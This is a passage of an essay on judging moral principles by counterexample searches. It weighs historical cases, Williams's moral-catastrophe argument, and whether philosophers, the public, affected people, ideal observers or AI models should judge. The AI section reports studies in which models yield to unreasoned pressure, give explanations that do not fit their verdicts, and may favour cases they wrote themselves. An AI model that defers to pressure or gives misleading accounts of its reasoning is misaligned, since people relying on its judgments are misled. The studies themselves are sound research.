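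A search exposes a false principle only if the searchers find a genuine counterexample and the judges accept it. If the searchers find one 50% of the time and the judges accept 5% of those, the detection rate is 2.5%. Perfect searchers would raise it only to 5%, while keeping the original searchers but using judges who accept 80% of genuine counterexamples would raise it to 40%. Even if true principles were never rejected, surviving a search with perfect searchers and the original judges would multiply the odds that a principle is true by only about 1.05.

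This is roughly what happened with slavery. Critics had found a good objection by Aristotle's time, and more stories about wrongly captured noblemen would have added little. Each further century wasn't a new test either, because the people judging the principle mostly had the same interests as the generation before them and had learned the same replies.

### Are we making a similar mistake?

The philosopher Evan Williams argues in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* (2015) that our own society is probably doing something terribly wrong without knowing it. He means serious wrongdoing on a scale comparable to victimising a million people a year, with responsibility spread widely through society.

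His first argument is inductive. Nearly every past society persecuted, enslaved or tortured people, and many who took part thought they were doing right. The Romans were proud of abolishing human sacrifice while they still kept slaves and crucified people. We are in much the same position, so we probably have blind spots too.

The second argument depends on how many ways there are to go wrong. Williams lists possible mistakes about abortion, prisons, world poverty, the treatment of animals and the interests of future generations, among others. If we are 95% sure that we are not catastrophically wrong about each of 15 independent matters, we should be only about 46% sure (0.95¹⁵) that we are not catastrophically wrong about any of them. He thinks this estimate is generous. Americans slaughter about a hundred million pigs a year, and if killing a pig were even a hundredth as bad as killing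 a person, this alone would be as bad as killing a million people a year.

The 46% figure is correct only if the errors are independent. If no two of the 15 errors could occur together, the chance of avoiding them all would be 25%, and if they always occurred together, it would be 95%. Williams notes that some of them exclude each other, since we can't punish the same criminals both too harshly and too leniently. But others probably go together. Someone who cares too little about strangers may be wrong about both foreign aid and future generations.

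Williams says that he is not a historian and that his account of past societies is largely his own impression. We also judge those societies by our own standards, which may be mistaken. But if those standards have led us to wrongly condemn nearly all earlier societies, we are making a large moral mistake ourselves.

A better reply is that far more of the people a policy harms can now vote, publish and sue, which should make it harder for a wrong like coverture to last. But animals and people not yet born, both on Williams's list, still can't object.

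Even if Williams is right, his argument doesn't show that any particular old principle is false. In his example, each of the 15 beliefs still has a 95% chance of being right. A society can also do great wrong while holding true principles, because it has its facts wrong or ignores its principles. Williams advises treating moral and scientific inquiry as urgent and keeping laws easy to change. In 1861 the US Congress passed the Corwin Amendment, which, if the states had ratified it, would have denied the federal government the power to abolish slavery.

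### Principles that are still standing

We can't say how often long survival is misleading, because nobody has listed the moral principles people held in, say, 1500 and counted how many later generations rejected. Suppose there were 200 such principles and people have since rejected 20. A historian of moral error would write about the 20, and a reader who knew only that book might conclude that old principles are always rejected eventually. The famous conjectures that mathematicians have settled are unrepresentative for a similar reason.

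The bias can also run the other way, since some of the 180 principles still accepted may be false without anyone having noticed. Some of the 20 rejected ones may have been true. People also don't agree on how to count principles. The ban on interest could be one principle or a dozen, depending on how finely we divide loans.

Aquinas's condemnation of interest was eventually rejected, but in the same article he says that a man must give back whatever he has gained wrongly, and that principle has lasted. Augustine had said much the same about eight centuries earlier, and courts still order thieves to return what they stole. Plato's example of the weapon shows that the duty has limits, because a thief should not return a stolen knife to an owner who has gone mad. But he can give it to someone else to keep until the owner recovers, so the duty is only delayed.

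The other principle is that nobody becomes a spouse without consenting. Blackstone quotes the old maxim that consent, not living together, makes a marriage. He adds that a woman abducted and forced into marriage may testify against the man, because she never consented and so can't properly be called his wife. People who find coverture appalling readily accept this principle.

These principles seem to differ from the ones that fell because they kept their support when different people came to judge them. Age alone doesn't separate the two kinds, and neither does the ability of their defenders. Women now vote, sit as judges and write about marriage, and they have rejected coverture but not the requirement of consent. Borrowers and lenders both want thieves to return what they steal. Support from people with opposed interests is a better test of a principle than much longer approval by a single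 group, although people with opposed interests could still share a mistake.

### How realists and relativists read the record

Moral realists and relativists disagree about whether this history contains any false principles. The simplest kind of relativist thinks an act is wrong only by the standards of some society. If Athens approved of slavery, slavery was right by Athenian standards, and later societies adopted different standards without correcting an error. On this view, a principle's long survival within a society is excellent evidence that it holds there. Williams aims his argument at fellow realists partly because a relativist would reject its first step.

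But relativists can find mistakes in the record too. Aristotle said that slavery is right only for people who can't reason for themselves, and that it benefits them. If few or none of the slaves in Athens fitted that description, Athenian slavery was wrong by the standard he used to defend it. Some people in Athens also thought slavery unjust, so a relativist has to say whose standards count as the city's.

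Moral realists think slavery was wrong in Athens whatever anyone there believed, so its defenders were mistaken and the long survival of their principle misled people. They then have to explain why later generations saw the matter more clearly, not just differently. For slavery and coverture, they can reasonably answer that later generations had heard from former slaves and from wives, and had better evidence of what both groups could do.

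A moral realist could reconcile the medieval condemnation of interest on loans with our acceptance of it by saying that it has always been wrong to exploit someone's desperate need. On this view, a lender who charges interest to a starving farmer is usually exploiting such need, while one who charges it to a shipowner usually is not. If this is right, the theologians had found a true principle about exploitation but stated it too broadly.

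## Whose verdicts should count

Slave owners and husbands were poor judges of slavery and coverture, but it is harder to say who would judge well. Someone has to decide whether the buyer in the slavery contract wrongs the man who wants to leave. The judges could be moral philosophers, the general public, the people the principle affects, imaginary judges with ideal qualities, or AI models.

### Moral philosophers

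Philosophers spend years separating questions that other people treat as one, such as whether a show affronts human dignity and whether it wrongs the performer. *Studying Philosophy Does Make People Better Thinkers* offers evidence that philosophy improves reasoning, based on the records of more than half a million American undergraduates. In a survey of 4,087 philosophers in 96 countries, reported in *An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise*, the vast majority said that moral expertise exists and that philosophical training contributes to it.

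If they are right, irrelevant details should sway philosophers less than they sway other people. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested this by varying the order in which people saw the cases. In one pair, somebody saves five people from a runaway boxcar, either by switching it to a track where it kills one person or by pushing one person in front of it. Of the philosophers who saw the pushing case first, 73% rated the two acts as morally equal, compared with 54% of those who saw the switching case first. Other academics and the general public shifted by about as much.

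The order of the cases also affected philosophers' opinion of the doctrine of double effect, which holds that harming someone as a means to a good end is worse than harming them as a side effect. Among those who saw the switching case first, 62% endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who saw the pushing case first.

In 2015 they published a larger study, *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, with 497 philosophers and 921 other academics. In one scenario, a disease is expected to kill 800 people. One programme would save 200 for certain, and another has a one-in-four chance of saving everybody. Philosophers chose the gamble 32% of the time when the options were worded in terms of people saved, and 79% of the time when the same options were worded in terms of deaths. The figures for other academics were 43% and 83%. Some participants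 had to wait 15 seconds and think about other ways of describing the case. They took nearly twice as long to answer, but the wording and the order of the scenarios influenced them just as much. Philosophers who claimed expertise on these problems were no less influenced than the others.

These results are less damaging than they look. The order of the cases made little difference this time to how many philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect, with 59% endorsing it in one order and 62% in the other. The average rating of switching moved by a full point on a seven-point scale depending on whether it came first or second, but the rating of pushing, which people condemned more clearly, moved by only 0.3, and counterexamples depend on clear verdicts. Organisers can also show the cases to different judges in different orders, so that the effects roughly cancel out across the panel.

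Later work has found at most a small advantage for philosophers. In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Horvath and Wiegmann (2021) tested laypeople and philosophers for five biases. In one scenario, Carl can make a noise that draws a shark away from five swimmers and towards a fisherman. Laypeople agreed more that he should do it when the question mentioned saving the five than when it mentioned killing the fisherman, while philosophers showed no significant difference. But Wiegmann acknowledged that the effect on laypeople would not be significant after correcting for the number of tests. The wording of a scenario like the one about the disease still affected philosophers' judgments.

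Philosophers may agree about some famous cases partly because they learned the standard answers as students. Daily Nous' *Does Studying Philosophy Develop Special Skills That Improve One’s Intuitions?* (2023) describes a study in Warsaw in which Bartosz Maćkiewicz and two colleagues followed 226 philosophy students for three and a half years. Around the time of their ethics course, the students changed their verdicts on Frankfurt's case about responsibility and on a well-known case about abortion, but not on another famous case in ethics. The researchers found no convincing sign that the training carried over to cases the students had not discussed in class. They think the students mostly adopted the standard answers. The result may not hold for professionals, since these were undergraduates, but if it does, a hundred philosophers who agree about a famous case may be repeating what a few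 teachers told them.

In *How moral philosophers can help society*, Mintz-Woo (2025) proposes a more modest role for philosophers. He distinguishes strong moral experts, who reliably reach true conclusions, from weak ones, who reliably work out what a moral position implies. He thinks philosophers are well placed to be weak experts, and that even if one group did reach the truth more often, we would have no reliable way to tell which group it was. In a search for counterexamples, philosophers could therefore establish what the consent principle implies about a case, and other people could give the verdict.

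### The general public

Ordinary people are numerous, and most of them have never learned the standard answers. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet showed that a majority can be much more reliable than its individual members. If 101 people judge independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. But if each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 2% of the time, so a large panel whose members share a prejudice is less reliable than a single judge.

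Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, collected answers from 70,000 people to three trolley problems. On average across countries, 81% would divert the trolley towards one person, 72% would do so if the track looped back so that the person's body stopped the trolley, and 51% would push a man off a footbridge. Support for the three sacrifices followed the same order in every country, but the level of support for each varied a great deal and was much lower in China and Japan than in the United States. The participants were volunteers on a popular website, and about a third were young, college-educated men.

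In *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma* (2022), Bago, Kovacs and colleagues studied 27,502 people in 45 countries. People in Eastern, Southern and Western countries were all less willing to accept a sacrifice that required physical force, such as a push. The evidence that force matters more when the harm is intended was inconclusive outside the West.

The choice of country therefore matters more for some principles than for others. Judges everywhere would probably agree that pushing is harder to justify than switching, but a principle that forbids the push would survive a majority vote in some countries and fail in others. Awad and colleagues think the shared ordering reflects basic features of human thought, though *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* objects that they gave no evidence for this. Even if they are right, the ordering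 could come from a shared heuristic of the kind that worries Williamson.

Awad and colleagues also found less support for sacrifice in countries where friends are hard to replace. They suggest that endorsing a sacrifice makes a person seem less trustworthy, which does the person more harm in those countries. Organisers should therefore let judges vote in private, although this won't help if social pressure has already changed what the judges believe.

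### The people affected

People affected by a principle often know facts that others overlook, and they have a strong reason to report a wrong. A roofer, for example, knows better than a philosopher how dangerous it is to work without a harness, and whether a worker who asks for one is likely to lose the job. Enslaved people and wives had both the knowledge and the reason to speak, but the judges of their time seldom asked for their views.

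The people affected also have something to gain or lose. If the roofer wants compensation, he might say that the firm wrongs him, and if he needs the work, he might deny it. A person can also get used to bad treatment and stop objecting to it. These problems are smaller when the question is factual, such as whether the roofer felt free to refuse. Organisers could therefore collect evidence from the people affected before anyone votes, include some of them on the panel, and publish their verdicts separately.

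### Ideal judges

John Rawls took nearly the opposite approach in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951). His "competent judges" have at least average intelligence and know the ordinary facts about the world. They consider reasons on both sides, try to allow for their prejudices, and have a sympathetic understanding of other people's interests. Rawls counted only the judgments they make with care and confidence when they have nothing to gain or lose. He also required that they not reach a judgment by consciously applying a moral principle, which is the condition any verdict has to meet.

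A year later, Roderick Firth went further and proposed that calling an act wrong means that an ideal observer would disapprove of it. This observer knows every non-moral fact, can vividly imagine how everyone is affected, has no special attachment to anyone, and is consistent. The proposal explains what was wrong with many earlier judges. For example, the slave owner was not disinterested, and the Athenian who thought slaves could not reason was wrong about the facts.

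Nobody can ask an ideal observer anything. Richard Brandt raised the deeper objection that two people could have all of Firth's qualities and still react differently because of how they grew up. But the descriptions are useful as a checklist for real judges. Organisers can test whether judges have understood the facts, leave out those with a direct stake, and repeat some cases a month later to see whether the answers change. Rawls's rule that judges must have nothing to gain would exclude many of the people affected, so their evidence would have to reach the panel in some other way.

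### AI models

An AI model can judge hundreds of thousands of cases, far more than any human panel. Organisers can also start a new conversation for each case, so that no verdict influences the next, which they can't do with people. People seem willing to trust its verdicts. Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025), in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, report that a model's perceived expertise was comparable to an ethicist's, but this doesn't show that the model's verdicts are correct.

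Older models were often unreliable. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) asked models from the Llama 2, Llama 3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generations to choose whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should kill. Changing the option labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" often reversed the choice, though the models did well when there was no real dilemma.

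*Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (Kim and Flanigan, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Cheung and colleagues, which found that models exaggerate human biases. For example, they favour doing nothing, and their decision can change when a question is reworded so that the same choice is expressed by "no" instead of "yes".

Kim and Flanigan tested how nine models, including GPT-4o and versions of Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen3, respond to pressure. They told each model that experts or most people preferred a certain answer, without giving reasons. On factual questions, strong pressure corrected 40% of wrong answers and made 32% of right ones wrong. On moral questions, it changed 37% of answers in both directions. Asking the models to reason step by step made them yield more often, whether the pressure was helpful or misleading.

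The equal rates on moral questions may be weak evidence about moral judgment. Before any pressure, the models agreed with the official moral answers only 50% of the time, as they would by guessing, so they had no apparent way to tell helpful pressure from harmful. But the study shows that a judge should not learn what anyone else thinks of a case. The models also differed in how often they changed their moral answers, from about one in seven for GPT-4o to about two in three for the smaller GPT-4o-mini.

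Newer models look steadier, at least when the wording changes. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5 in 2026. Each model kept the same verdict in at least 90% of reworded cases. Switching from quick answers to extended reasoning changed 1% of verdicts for Claude and Gemini, 6% for GPT-5.5, 8% for DeepSeek and 9% for Qwen. The models are only roughly comparable, because Claude used an average of 33 tokens of reasoning per answer and Qwen used 2,639. The study did not change the labels or apply pressure, so these models may still have the other weaknesses.

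All five models agreed on 79 of the 100 cases when they answered quickly. On the other 21, they agreed about as often as they would by chance. Extended reasoning increased their agreement, but by so little that it might be luck. AI judges may therefore be consistent mainly on the cases where organisers need them least.

AI models' explanations are not a good guide either. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, Singh and colleagues, 2026), AI graders scored the moral reasoning of 13 models on the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six-stage scale. The graders placed 86% of the answers in the top two stages, compared with about 20% for human adults, and the models' style of reasoning hardly changed between dilemmas. Some models, including Llama 4 Scout, gave lofty reasons that did not fit their choices. A persuasive explanation from such a model is weak evidence that its verdict is right.

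### How many votes to require

The organisers need a rule for combining the judges' verdicts, and the rule can matter as much as the choice of judges. Suppose five judges each make a mistake on 10% of cases, independently of one another. A judge can mistakenly accept a case as a counterexample when the principle actually gives the right answer, or reject a genuine counterexample.

| Votes needed to accept a counterexample | Chance of accepting a harmless case | Chance of accepting a genuine counterexample | Chance of rejecting a true principle after 100 harmless cases |
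|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | over 99.9% | almost 100% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 99% | 58% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 92% | 4.5% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 59% | 0.1% |

If five judges are each right 90% of the time, independently of one another, a panel that needs only one vote to accept a counterexample will wrongly accept 41% of harmless cases (1 − 0.9⁵). Requiring unanimity nearly eliminates that mistake, but the panel then rejects 41% of genuine counterexamples, because a single mistaken judge can block one.

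A simple majority seems safe for one case, but over a long search it would reject most true principles. Requiring four votes works much better for 100 cases. Unanimity becomes more attractive as the search grows, especially if a false principle has several counterexamples. If the searcher finds five counterexamples and the judges' mistakes on them are independent, a panel that must be unanimous will accept at least one of them about 99% of the time.

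These rules work only against independent mistakes. Suppose all five judges wrongly accept the same 5% of harmless cases, and independent mistakes account for the rest of each judge's 10% error rate. A majority then accepts about 5.1% of harmless cases, and a unanimous panel accepts 5.0%. Making the rule stricter hardly helps, so the organisers would do better to find judges who make different mistakes.

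### Judges who already agree with the principle

The choice of judges can decide the result before the search begins. If defenders of the consent principle exclude anyone who "doesn't understand the importance of autonomy", they may remove the very people who would accept the slavery contract as a counterexample. Rawls saw this danger and insisted that we should not define competent judges by the principles they accept.

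A fair test for selecting judges would use cases on which the principle and its main rivals agree. Someone who thinks a surgeon may operate on a patient who refuses is probably a poor judge of consent on anyone's view. The slavery contract can't be part of the test, because it is the case the judges have to decide. AI models need similar care, because a model trained to follow a principle may simply apply it, and its answers then shouldn't count as verdicts.

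A model that both searches for counterexamples and judges them may recognise only the kinds it would have thought of, or it may find its own cases too convincing. Opus 4.5 was much more willing than people to accept the counterexamples it had written for Drucker and Mahowald. Because it had written all of them, this doesn't show whether it favoured its own work or was lenient in general. To find out, organisers could have two models write 50 cases each and judge all 100 without knowing who wrote them. If each model accepts more of its own cases than the other model does, neither should judge its own.

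### Groups that never agree

Two groups sometimes disagree because they believe different facts or picture the case differently, and more information may resolve the disagreement. If it doesn't, combining their votes hides the disagreement. Suppose 70% of philosophers accept a counterexample and 40% of the public do. A panel with 100 of each accepts it by 55% to 45%. If the organisers add another 200 members of the public who vote the same way, support falls to 47.5% and the principle survives, although nobody has changed their mind.

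A searcher can often avoid the disagreement by changing the case. If the groups disagree about keeping the volunteer in the sealed room for a week, they may agree about a year. One case that both groups accept as a counterexample is enough to reject the principle.

When no such case turns up, the organisers can report each group's results separately. They might say that the principle survived 500 cases before a random sample of French adults but failed before a panel of philosophers, with rejection requiring four-fifths of the votes in both groups. Readers could then decide how much weight to give each group, which they couldn't do if told only that the principle survived.

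Naming the judges is compatible with believing that moral truth is the same for every group. A realist may object that it gives up on truth, because she wants to know whether the buyer wrongs the man, and learning that French adults think he doesn't would not settle that. But a doctor who records which device measured a patient's blood pressure still believes that the patient has one blood pressure, and the record helps if the device turns out to be faulty.

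The objection has some force, because a full description of the judges doesn't tell us whether to trust them. A report that a principle survived a search judged by slave owners would be accurate but nearly worthless. The organisers should also publish what they know about the judges' reliability, such as how much the order of the cases affected them and who had a stake in the result. Anyone who acts on the principle will still have to decide which judges to believe.

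### Who should judge the Wackenheim case?

To test the consent principle, the judges would have to say whether the customers who threw Manuel Wackenheim wronged him. The candidates would approach that question differently.

If philosophers decide, they will probably separate the affront to dignity from any wrong to Wackenheim, a distinction the courts didn't need to make. Philosophers who know the case from a seminar may already have a standard answer. If the public decides, a random sample of French adults would be a natural choice, but people in another country might give a different verdict.

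Rawls would exclude Wackenheim, who stood to lose his income, and look for people with nothing at stake who understood both his need for work and the protesters' fears. Frydman, who advised the court, may have come close to this standard, since he had no evident personal interest and appealed to inner conviction. But he was answering a legal question about dignity. Firth's observer would also know whether Wackenheim could have found other work and whether the shows changed how strangers treated people with dwarfism, though nobody had established either with certainty.

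AI models may have read the court's decision during training and could repeat it. Organisers would need to change the names, the country and the details of the show, and then check that the models don't recognise the case.

If the people affected decide, Wackenheim has the strongest claim, and he complained about the ban, not the customers. The association of people of short stature could reply that the shows affected its members too, so they should also have a vote. But the members never consented, so if the shows did affect them, the case falls outside the consent principle and there is nothing for them to vote on.
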